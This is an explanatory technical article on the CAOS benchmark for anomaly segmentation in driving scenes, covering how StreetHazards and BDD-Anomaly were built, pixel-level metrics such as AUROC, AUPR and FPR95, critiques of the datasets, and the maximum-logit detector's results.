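# The CAOS benchmark: StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly for finding unfamiliar objects in driving scenes

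## What anomaly segmentation asks of a model and how it is scored

The Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark tests computer-vision systems on street scenes. It measures how well a system trained on ordinary traffic can mark the pixels of a kind of object that was not in its training data, such as a sheep standing in the road.

Anomaly segmentation builds on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes. For driving, the list usually has a dozen to two dozen classes, such as road, building, vegetation, pedestrian and vehicle. Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street images used to train many driving models, has 19. A neural network learns from the labelled images and then predicts a class for each pixel of any new image.

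Because the list of categories is closed, such a network cannot classify an object as none of them, as Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. If a sofa falls off a lorry, the network must still assign the sofa's pixels to known categories. It might label them vehicle or wall, which would at least register as an obstacle, but it might also label them road. Chan and colleagues also note that these networks tend to be overconfident even on objects absent from their training, so their confidence is not a dependable warning.

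Newer models have not removed the limitation. In *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling*, Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) still describe most segmentation models as limited to a fixed set of classes and too confident when they misclassify new content. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an example of a closed-set model missing obstacles on the road altogether. Open-vocabulary models match parts of an image to a list of words that anyone can extend. But in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) observe that someone must still fix that list before the model runs, and that nobody can list every object that might turn up on a road.

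### Marking the object instead of the image

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel a score for how likely it is to belong to an object outside the training classes. Chan and colleagues, like the CAOS papers, use "anomaly" to mean an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a strange colour is still a car, so it does not count. Some cases are less clear, such as whether a rickshaw is a car. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) instead keep "anomaly" for odd members of a known class and call objects from unknown classes "out-of-distribution". The CAOS papers use the two terms interchangeably.

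In most earlier work, models judged whole images. Researchers usually trained a classifier on one collection of images, mixed in images from another, and checked whether some score could separate the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against photographs of scenes and against random noise. Even WildDash, a driving dataset, tested for unfamiliar content with fifteen images from other domains, and the correct answer was to mark every pixel in them as anomalous.

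In an image of a street with a sheep in it, nearly everything is ordinary. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) designed CAOS for images of this kind in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation*. They argued that a self-driving car can handle an unfamiliar object more safely if it knows where the object is. A single alarm for the whole image would not show whether the sheep is in the lane or in the field beside it.

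Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a system that flags an anomaly could switch to a "conservative fallback policy" or defer to human judgment. For a car, the first might mean slowing down and the second might mean calling a remote operator. Neither response requires identifying the object. Both are wasteful when the alarm is false, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a detector saves money if it catches most anomalies while rarely calling on a person. CAOS scores only the flagging, not what the vehicle does next.

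### Logits, softmax and the anomaly score

For each pixel the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

Ordinary segmentation gives each pixel the class with the highest probability. If three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Subtracting 4 from each logit gives 1, −2 and −3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a logit is a rough measure of the evidence for a class, a pixel with weak evidence for every class can get the same 93.6% as a pixel with strong evidence for road.

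The exponential makes this worse. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot, and they found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that networks built from ReLUs, a very common component, almost always make high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data. A sofa on the road is much closer to the training data than noise is, so neither result establishes how a segmentation network will respond to one. Still, they are reason enough not to treat a 90% probability as a 90% chance of being right.

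The probabilities are still useful for ranking. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their CIFAR-10 classifier unfamiliar photographs of scenes, its top probability still averaged 72%. The average was higher on familiar images, and a random familiar image scored higher than a random scene about 95% of the time.

A detector therefore needs only a score that tends to be higher on anomalous pixels than on ordinary ones. Two simple scores can be computed directly from the segmentation network's output at each pixel: the negative of the highest class probability (maximum softmax probability, or MSP) and the negative of the highest logit (MaxLogit). The user then sets a threshold and flags every pixel that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalous pixels but also flags more ordinary ones.

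At any given threshold there are true positives (TP, anomalous pixels that the detector flags), false negatives (FN, anomalous pixels that it misses), false positives (FP, ordinary pixels that it flags) and true negatives (TN, ordinary pixels that it leaves alone). Three ratios follow:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

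Recall is also called the true-positive rate. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because, when anomalies fill less than 1% of the pixels, a detector that never flags anything is more than 99% accurate.

### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

CAOS uses three standard metrics. Two of them measure performance across all thresholds, which suits a benchmark because nobody knows in advance which threshold a particular car maker would choose.

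AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random anomalous pixel scores higher than a random ordinary one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{anomalous}} > s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%, however rare anomalies are.

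AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Software usually computes it as average precision (AP). The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are the recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Each precision value counts in proportion to the recall gained at that step. Guessing scores roughly the share of anomalous pixels in the data, so an AUPR means little until one knows that share.

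FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels:

$$\text{FPR95} = \min_{\delta}\,\{\text{FPR}(\delta) : \text{recall}(\delta) \ge 0.95\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the threshold, and a lower FPR95 is better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest treating the required recall as a "safety threshold" and FPR95 as a measure of the false alarms needed to reach it.

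### What rare anomalies do to the scores

Images in CAOS measure 720 × 1280 pixels, or 921,600 in all. In BDD-Anomaly, the half of the benchmark made of real photographs, anomalous objects fill 0.83% of the image on average. An image with exactly that share has about 7,650 anomalous pixels. Take a detector with an FPR95 of 14%, and set the threshold at 95% recall:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
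|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous pixels | 7,270 | 380 | 7,650 |
| Ordinary pixels | 128,000 | 786,000 | 914,000 |

The detector flags nearly the whole object and does not flag 86% of the ordinary pixels. But only 7,270 of the roughly 135,000 pixels it flags are anomalous, so its precision is 5.4%, or about 18 false positives for every true positive.

The 14% in the example is a real result from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2022), the later version of the 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. They report an FPR95 of 14.0% for MaxLogit on BDD-Anomaly, with an AUROC of 92.6% and an AUPR of 5.4%. That AUPR matches the precision in the example only by coincidence, since AUPR averages over all levels of recall. They computed each metric image by image and then averaged, a choice that later researchers dispute, so the three figures do not describe any single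 picture. They do show that the same detector can look excellent on one metric and dismal on another.

AUROC stays high because it is built from recall, which is a share of the anomalous pixels, and the false-positive rate, which is a share of the ordinary ones, so the relative size of the two groups doesn't affect it. A curve that passes through 95% recall at a 14% false-positive rate must enclose at least 0.95 × 0.86, or about 82%, of the area. Precision does depend on the groups' relative size, because it compares counts from both. An AUROC of 92.6% means that a random ordinary pixel outranks a random anomalous one 7.4% of the time. The average anomalous pixel in the example would therefore have about 68,000 of the 914,000 ordinary pixels ranked above it, nearly nine times the number of anomalous pixels in the whole image.

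To reach 50% precision at 95% recall, the detector would have to cut its false-positive rate from 14% to about 0.8%. With the same recall and its current 14% false-positive rate, its precision would be about 53% on RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 web photographs that Chan and colleagues assembled, because anomalies cover 13.83% of the pixels there. AUPR values are therefore not comparable between datasets with different shares of anomalous pixels. An AUPR of 5.4% on BDD-Anomaly is about six and a half times the score from random guessing.

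For simplicity, the example treats every pixel outside the anomaly as ordinary, whereas Chan and colleagues count only 81.28% of BDD-Anomaly's pixels as ordinary and the rest as unlabelled. Leaving out the unlabelled pixels reduces the false alarms to about 105,000 but raises precision to only 6.5%.

Many researchers conclude that AUPR is simply the better metric when anomalies are rare. Shoeb and colleagues prefer it for that reason, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, warns that AUROC neglects precision in imbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They prove that the two metrics are close relatives:

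$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right] \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a random anomalous pixel, $\pi$ is the share of anomalous pixels, and $F(t)$ is the share of all pixels that score above $t$. Of the differences between AUROC and AUPR, only the division by $F(t)$ depends on the detector. At the threshold in the example, the detector flags 14.7% of all pixels. Its false-positive rate of 14% counts as a penalty of 0.14 in the AUROC average, while the same errors count as a penalty of 0.95 in AUPR.

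The division also means that AUPR gives the most weight to corrections among the highest-scoring pixels, while AUROC weights every correction equally. McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between them should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how rare the positive class is. Where misses do far more harm than false alarms, they recommend a metric that gives more weight to corrections among low-scoring pixels. Missing an obstacle in front of a moving car fits that description, so there is reason to watch FPR95, which depends on the anomalous pixels that are hardest to catch. But a car that brakes for shadows is also dangerous, and its detector would soon be switched off. AUPR is the metric that exposes this problem, so it makes sense to report all three.

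All three metrics also count pixels rather than objects. The 380 missed pixels in the example could be the outline of one large animal or the whole of a small one farther down the road. Chan and colleagues caution that pixel-level metrics may neglect small anomalies for this reason.

### The benchmark in brief

CAOS consists of two datasets, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. StreetHazards contains simulated street scenes with foreign objects inserted, while BDD-Anomaly contains real driving photographs in which a few ordinary classes serve as the unknown objects. Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart, Mantas Mazeika, Mohammadreza Mostajabi, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song released the benchmark in November 2019. Andy Zou and Joe Kwon joined them for the expanded paper, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in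 2022.

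## How StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly were built

Two earlier datasets, Lost and Found and Fishyscapes, showed unfamiliar objects in ordinary street scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues saw problems with both and designed CAOS to avoid them.

*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced real photographs of small hazards and lost cargo on the road. Only nine of the objects in its test images are absent from its training images. Hendrycks and colleagues count 35 distinct objects in the dataset and point out that methods may train on many of them. They wanted a test in which every anomalous object is new to the detector. They also wanted larger objects and more varied scenes than those in Lost and Found. Its images all come from one city, and anomalies fill 0.11% of the average image, far less than in BDD-Anomaly.

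Hermann Blum and colleagues released Fishyscapes in 2019. They built much of the dataset by cutting objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of other photographs and blending them into Cityscapes street scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the pasted objects are often lit from a different direction than the street around them and sit at unnatural angles. A detector could score well by detecting signs of pasting, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. Their evidence is a figure in which they estimated the direction of the light by eye in one image from each dataset.

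The objection does not apply to all of Fishyscapes. One of its three parts is a relabelled selection from Lost and Found, with real objects in real scenes, as Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. They also describe two safeguards in the pasted parts. Blum's team altered the Cityscapes images themselves, so that the pasted pixels were not the only altered ones, and pasted in some objects from known classes, such as cars, to expose detectors that react to the pasting. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) uses the same control, adding cars, buses, people and other Cityscapes classes to its test images alongside 25 kinds of unfamiliar object.

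### StreetHazards: putting the object in before the picture is taken

Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetHazards with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. They placed a 3D model of a foreign object in one of the simulator's 3D towns, chose the weather and time of day, and re-rendered the whole scene. The same simulated sun therefore lit the object and the street, and the object had no visible cut edges. The software also produced a label map for each image. Getting foreign objects to render properly took several months and required changes to both CARLA and the Unreal Engine.

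The researchers split the data by town. Three towns supply 5,125 training images, a fourth supplies 1,031 validation images, and a fifth and sixth supply 1,500 test images. Foreign objects appear only in the test images, so nobody can use the validation images to tune a detector on anomalies.

Testing in new towns stops a network from succeeding by memorising particular streets, but unfamiliar buildings may cause some false alarms. That effect is probably modest, since Bogdoll and colleagues describe the CARLA towns as slight variations on one theme. They also note that StreetHazards contains driving sequences as well as single shots. Neighbouring frames in a sequence resemble each other, so the 1,500 test images amount to fewer than 1,500 independent tests.

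Networks train on 12 classes: road, street lines, traffic signs, sidewalk, pedestrian, vehicle, building, wall, pole, fence, vegetation and background, which covers everything else. A thirteenth class, anomaly, exists only in the test labels.

The anomalies are 250 different models from two 3D libraries, the Digimation Model Bank Library and ShapeNetSem. They include animals, vehicles, weapons, appliances, household items, electronics, musical instruments and a miscellaneous group. They range from things a driver might meet, such as dogs, sheep and sofas, to whales, pirate ships, grandfather clocks, bassoons and a lunar module. Hendrycks and colleagues left out playground equipment and various trees and plants because these already occur in the simulated towns.

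### Problems with the simulated objects

Hendrycks and colleagues say in an appendix that the objects may not be their natural size or in their usual surroundings. Bogdoll and colleagues confirm this from the images: the objects are often in implausible places or at unrealistic scales, and most are in parts of the picture that do not matter for driving. A StreetHazards score therefore measures how well a detector notices strange things in a street more than how well it notices obstacles in the car's path. Bogdoll and colleagues compare it with CARLA-WildLife, a simulated dataset from 2022 with only 18 types of object, all of them on the road ahead. They add that an object can appear at the wrong size or in the wrong place in reality, for example on a billboard.

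Rendering also removes the pasting cues, but other artificial cues may remain. The models of unfamiliar objects come from outside libraries, while the ordinary cars and buildings come with the simulator. A detector might therefore respond to a difference in modelling style, such as smoother surfaces or simpler textures. Inserting some ordinary cars from the outside libraries would test for this. Blum's team ran a similar test with pasted objects, but Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such control.

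The training classes also overlap with the anomalies. "Vehicle" is a training class, yet the anomalies include fire trucks, military trucks, dump trucks, tractors, trailers and motorcycles. A fire truck is a vehicle, so by the benchmark's definition it is not an anomaly. A network that confidently labels it a vehicle has segmented it correctly, but the benchmark counts this as a missed anomaly.

The exclusion of playground equipment suggests how this happened. The team apparently checked whether an object already appeared in the simulated towns, not whether it fit a class name. By that standard, a fire truck can be new even though vehicles are not. The overlap is an observation from comparing the two lists, not a published finding. How much it lowers scores is unclear, because the paper does not break down the 250 models by category or list the vehicles that drive around the training towns.

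### BDD-Anomaly: hiding ordinary classes

The unfamiliar objects in BDD-Anomaly were already in the photographs rather than inserted. Hendrycks and colleagues took 8,000 photographs with pixel labels from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. These were originally split into 7,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a few of the 18 labelled classes as unknowns and moved every image containing one of them into a new test set, so the images left for training should contain none of those classes.

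The method takes little effort, and the images have real lighting, weather and camera noise. But it depends on complete labels. If an annotator overlooked a distant bicycle, that image stays in the training set and the network is trained on a supposedly unknown object.

There are two versions of the dataset, and the name does not distinguish them:

| | Hidden classes | Training | Validation | Test |
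|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 version | motorcycle, train | 6,688 | 951 | 361 |
| Later version | motorcycle, train, bicycle | 6,280 | 910 | 810 |

Both versions split the same 8,000 photographs. Withholding bicycles from training moved another 449 images into the test set, more than half of its new total. The share of anomalous pixels hardly changed, from 0.8% in the 361-image version (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2020, *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*) to 0.83% in the 810-image version (Chan and colleagues). Random guessing therefore gets about the same AUPR on both. This makes it easy to overlook that a network should flag bicycles only in the later version, since the 2019 version includes them in training.

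Results from the two versions cannot be compared. A citation may not show which version a paper used, because the preprint kept its 2019 identifier through all its revisions, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already added bicycles in a draft that listed only the six original authors. The number of test images is a more reliable way to identify the version than the year.

### Unknown objects that everyone knows

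Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for adding bicycles to the hidden classes, but the change partly fixes a flaw that other researchers found in the 2019 version. That version hid motorcycles and trains but kept bicycles and buses, which look much like them, as known classes. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, use these pairs to argue that it is hard to hide a class without leaving a similar one among the known classes. Grcić and colleagues add that the scoring penalizes mistaking a motorcycle for a bicycle as heavily as mistaking it for a person. Hiding bicycles fixes the problem for motorcycles but not for trains, because buses are still a training class in the later version.

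Trains probably have little effect on the overall score. Hendrycks and colleagues count 180 trains in BDD100K, against 4,296 motorcycles and 10,229 bicycles. These counts must cover far more than the test set, in which Chan and colleagues count 1,231 separate anomalous regions. If the test set has roughly the same proportions, about 99% of its unknown objects are motorcycles or bicycles.

The two groups of critics tried different remedies. Bevandić and colleagues paste animals into street scenes, which avoids unknown classes that closely resemble known ones but brings back the problem of unnatural pasting. Grcić and colleagues use only real photographs and withhold every human class from training, so that no similar class remains among the known ones. Their dataset, Vistas-NP, has 11,167 test images from around the world. But its unknown objects are pedestrians, who are even less representative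 of unexpected hazards such as a sofa on the motorway.

Bicycles and motorcycles, two of BDD-Anomaly's hidden classes, are among the most common things on a road. Bogdoll and colleagues observe that hidden classes of this kind are usually not rare in the real world. BDD-Anomaly tests whether a network detects a class withheld from its training. To the network, such a class is a fair stand-in for a new one, provided it has not appeared in any of the network's training data. Many driving models do not meet this condition because they are trained on Cityscapes, which labels bicycles, motorcycles and trains. Chan and colleagues therefore chose not to run experiments on BDD-Anomaly. Anyone who uses BDD-Anomaly has to train a network on the dataset's training split.

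Chan's team gave the labels as a second reason, showing several images in which annotators had marked ordinary objects as trains or bicycles. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the labels by hand, estimated that errors affect 3.9% of validation images, and concluded that the impact is small. As stated, that estimate does not address the problem, because the validation images contain no anomalies and the errors Chan's team found are false anomaly labels. When anomalies fill less than 1% of a typical image, one wrongly labelled car can dominate that image's score.

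### What users can download

The code repository provides the StreetHazards images and labels, with the training set as a separate, optional download. It also contains scripts to train a segmentation network and evaluate it on the anomalies, along with a link to trained weights.

For BDD-Anomaly, the repository supplies only the labels and part of the code that produced them. Hendrycks explains on the repository's front page, *Scaling OOD Detection*, that the team cannot redistribute BDD100K's photographs. Users have to download the 10,000-image set from the BDD website and match the photographs to the labels by their identifiers.

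Bogdoll and colleagues list CAOS under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, while BDD100K's terms permit educational, research and not-for-profit use. A company testing a commercial product can rely on the MIT licence for CAOS's own material, but not for the BDD photographs.

### The case for a different benchmark

Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan partly in response to CAOS and Fishyscapes. They consider both benchmarks' synthetic images unrealistic and unrepresentative of real situations. They also fault CAOS for having no public leaderboard or benchmark suite. The CAOS repository has an evaluation script, but no common service scores everyone's method in the same way. Because the CAOS test labels are public, researchers can also tune a method to these particular anomalies, deliberately or not. Chan's team keeps its test labels private and scores the predictions that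 researchers submit.

They support their case by comparing datasets of real images. The table below gives most of the comparison, with the Fishyscapes image count corrected using their appendix. RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are the two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Scenes | Types of anomaly | Anomalous pixels | Average size of an anomalous region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
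| BDD-Anomaly (later version) | 810 | 810 | 3 | 0.83% | 0.55% of image |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation) | 100 | 12 | 7 | 0.23% | 0.13% |
| Lost and Found (test) | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 13.83% | 4.12% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

BDD-Anomaly has by far the fewest types of anomaly, which is the strongest point against it. Its figures for scenes and weather are better. Chan and colleagues write that its scenes lack diversity because the images are usually video frames from single locations, but their table lists 810 scenes in 810 images, more than all the other datasets in the table combined. They also record clear weather, rain, snow and night-time in BDD-Anomaly. The RoadAnomaly21 photographs come from all over the world but show only clear weather and snow.

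BDD-Anomaly has only three categories of anomaly, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it has far more individual objects than Lost and Found. Hundreds of different bicycles, at different distances and partly hidden behind different things, are a harder test than the same few objects filmed repeatedly. But because they are all bicycles, a method that happens to be good at spotting thin frames and spoked wheels would seem better at finding unfamiliar objects than it is.

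The main defence of CAOS is that Hendrycks and colleagues meant its two datasets to be used together, StreetHazards for diversity and BDD-Anomaly for realism. A method that exploits quirks of rendered images should do badly on the photographs in BDD-Anomaly, and one that is only good at detecting two-wheelers should do badly on the 250 assorted object models in StreetHazards. The pairing is a sensible way to catch such narrow methods. It is weaker as evidence that a method will work on the road, because no part of CAOS is designed to show a truly strange object in a real photograph, and a detector could handle strange objects and real photographs separately but fail when they are combined.

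RoadAnomaly21 does combine the two, but in only 100 images, and Chan and colleagues say that certifying a system as fit for deployment would require at least a larger dataset. Bogdoll and colleagues explain that such datasets stay small because strange objects seldom appear in ordinary traffic, so researchers have to choose them and place them on the road by hand, and cannot stage situations that would be dangerous to film.

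## The authors' experiments and the maximum-logit score

Hendrycks and colleagues ran several simple detectors on CAOS to see how hard it was. In the 2019 paper, MSP was the best of the standard detectors. The 2022 paper added MaxLogit, which beat every other detector in its comparison on both datasets. The 2019 paper had already used MaxLogit on whole photographs with several labels each, but not for segmentation.

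All the detectors except one use the same kind of segmentation network. A ResNet-101 encoder turns the image into a grid of features, and a PSPNet decoder turns the features into class scores for every pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network for 20 epochs (passes through the training images). They did not tune any detector on anomalies, and they left out ODIN, a well-known method whose settings researchers usually tune that way.

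Besides MSP, the detectors compared with MaxLogit were:

- Background, the probability of the catch-all background class, where strange objects might end up.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on the same image with different random units switched off. The score is the variance of a pixel's class probabilities between runs, averaged over the classes.
- An autoencoder, the one detector without a segmentation network. It compresses the image and reconstructs it, and the score is the reconstruction error at each pixel. The hope is that it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly.
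- A confidence branch, an extra output that estimates how reliable the prediction is. During training, a low confidence value mixes part of the correct answer into the prediction, at the price of a penalty.
- MSP with a conditional random field (CRF), in the 2019 paper only. The CRF adjusts the class probabilities so that nearby pixels of similar colour tend to agree, and the detector then takes the highest probability as usual.

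### How MaxLogit works

MaxLogit skips the softmax and scores each pixel by its largest logit, with the sign reversed:

$$s = -\max_k z_k$$

The segmentation stays the same because the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The score needs no extra training or second run of the network.

A network with three classes might have to classify two pixels. One is familiar but ambiguous, such as a pixel of masonry that could be building or wall. The other belongs to a type of object that was not in its training data.

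| Pixel | Logits | Highest probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 3 |

MSP ranks the masonry as more anomalous than the unfamiliar object because the masonry's probability is split between two classes. MaxLogit reverses this order because no class has a high logit for the unfamiliar object.

The logits in the table are invented, but *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar failure in a real classifier. The classifier gave a familiar CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and an unfamiliar photograph of a house number 0.99. The paper's score, computed from the logits, was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

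### What the softmax takes away

Taking the logarithm of the highest probability shows how the two scores are related:

$$\log p_{\max} = \log \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The last term, the log-sum-exp, is a smoothed version of the maximum. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference that a detector could use. Liu and colleagues make this argument for their energy score, which in its simplest form is the negative of the log-sum-exp:

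$$E = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

MaxLogit and energy are close relatives. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the bounds for $K$ classes:

$$z_{\max} < -E \le z_{\max} + \log K$$

The gap is exactly $-\log p_{\max}$, by the first equation. With the 12 classes of StreetHazards, it is at most 2.48 and usually much smaller. It is 0.11 when the highest probability is 0.9, and 0.69 when it is 0.5. The two scores therefore differ mainly on ambiguous pixels.

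Rearranging the same equation gives

$$-z_{\max} = E - \log p_{\max}$$

so the MaxLogit score is the energy score plus a penalty for low softmax confidence. It lies between energy and MSP, and there is some sign of this in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the three scores on image classifiers. MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, energy on a MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer. MaxLogit came first or second each time, but no score was best for every network.

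### Results on CAOS

The 2022 results are below, in percent. Lower is better for FPR95 only.

| | StreetHazards FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 26.5 | 89.3 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 92.6 | 5.4 |
| MSP | 33.7 | 87.7 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 87.7 | 3.7 |
| Dropout | 79.4 | 69.9 | 7.5 | 16.6 | 90.8 | 4.3 |
| Confidence branch | 68.4 | 65.7 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 85.6 | 3.9 |
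| Background | 69.0 | 58.6 | 4.5 | 40.1 | 69.7 | 1.1 |
| Autoencoder | 91.7 | 66.1 | 2.2 | 74.1 | 64.0 | 0.7 |

MaxLogit has the best result in every column. Although it amounts to MSP with one step of the calculation removed, the gain is large. It reduces FPR95 by about a fifth on StreetHazards and by more than two-fifths on BDD-Anomaly. In a BDD-Anomaly image with 914,000 ordinary pixels, the drop from 24.5% to 14.0% means about 96,000 fewer false alarms.

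Hendrycks and colleagues call the maximum-logit score's margin over all other methods substantial. That is fair for MSP, apart from the 1.6-point difference in AUROC on StreetHazards, but dropout is not far behind on BDD-Anomaly. The results have no error bars, so it is hard to say how much the smaller gaps would vary if the networks were retrained.

On StreetHazards, dropout has the second-best AUPR but the second-worst FPR95. The pixels it scores highest are relatively often anomalous, but it gives many other anomalous pixels very low scores. One would expect this if the network sometimes assigns a strange object to the same wrong class in every run, because the variance between runs is then close to zero.

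The 2022 table omits the CRF, but the CRF's StreetHazards results can be compared with MaxLogit's because the two papers report identical figures on that dataset for every detector they share. MaxLogit does better on all three measures than MSP with the CRF, which had an FPR95 of 29.9%, an AUROC of 88.1% and an AUPR of 6.5%.

The BDD-Anomaly figures did change between the papers, along with the dataset. The background detector's AUROC rose from 31.2%, well below chance, to 69.7%, and the confidence branch's rose from 61.2% to 85.6%. Hiding bicycles as well required training new networks, so either the extra hidden class or the retraining could have caused the changes. Either way, the weaker detectors' scores on BDD-Anomaly are not very stable.

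### Do all the detectors beat chance?

The 2022 paper states that all methods perform substantially better than chance, whereas the 2019 paper said this only of most methods. The earlier wording was more accurate, because the autoencoder's AUPR on BDD-Anomaly was 0.7%, below the roughly 0.83% expected from guessing.

The autoencoder does beat guessing on the other two metrics, with an AUROC of 64.0% against 50% and an FPR95 of 74.1% against 95%. A detector can have this combination of scores if it ranks anomalous pixels somewhat above average but puts ordinary pixels at the very top. Leaves and other fine textures are hard to reconstruct, so they may fill the top of the autoencoder's ranking.

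The background detector's 1.1% is hardly better. If the evaluation left out unlabelled pixels, the chance level would be about 1.0%, based on Chan and colleagues' pixel counts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the background class may not match rare visual features. A network learns that class from particular things in the training images, and training doesn't teach it to assign every new object to that class.

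### Results on other datasets

The 2022 paper also compares MSP and MaxLogit on two older sets of real photographs: the part of Fishyscapes taken from Lost and Found, and Road Anomaly, which has 60 images from the web. MaxLogit's gains on Road Anomaly are modest. FPR95 falls from 68.4% to 64.9%, AUROC rises from 73.8% to 78.0%, and AUPR rises from 20.6% to 24.4%.

The paper reports that on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, MaxLogit cuts FPR95 from 45.6% to 18.8% and raises AUPR from 6.0% to 38.1%. The two MaxLogit figures appear to be swapped. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which the paper cites for this comparison, reports an FPR95 of 38.13% and an average precision of 18.77% for MaxLogit. All the other figures in the comparison match after rounding. With the figures corrected, MaxLogit still improves both metrics, but it lowers FPR95 by about 7 percentage points instead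 of 27.

Even that smaller gain depends on the network. When Jung and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50, MaxLogit had a worse FPR95 than MSP (49.0% versus 45.0%), although its AUROC and average precision were better.

For whole images, Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit had a larger advantage on networks with many classes. For a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, its AUROC was 87.2% against 84.6%, and for one trained on the 365 scene types of Places365, it was 85.8% against 76.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the two scores were almost level at 90.22% and 90.08%.

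Some of these gains come from easy test images. The Places365 average covers five test sets, including random noise and computer-generated blobs. MaxLogit raised AUROC from 72% to 98% on the blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of 69 unfamiliar scene types.

The team also used photographs of unfamiliar species to test networks trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from roughly 54% to 62 or 63%. The paper states that MaxLogit outperformed MSP on every test set, but it did slightly worse on mammals for two of the three networks.

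### Does the number of classes explain the gain?

Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument for MaxLogit is that large datasets contain many similar classes. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, so a network may divide its probability among several of them when it sees an ordinary terrier, and MSP then treats the terrier as unfamiliar. In their conference slides, they describe this as fine-grained classes diluting the probability.

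MaxLogit added almost nothing on CIFAR-10 but a good deal more on CAOS, even though StreetHazards has only 12 training classes, much closer to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. This suggests that the number of classes doesn't explain how much MaxLogit helps.

The CIFAR-10 result may understate how much logits help when there are few classes. Liu and colleagues compared MSP with energy in a CIFAR-10 classifier, setting the threshold for each score to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six test sets, the classifier also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar images with MSP and 33.0% with energy. AUROC was only one point higher with energy, so a comparison based on AUROC alone could miss most of the improvement.

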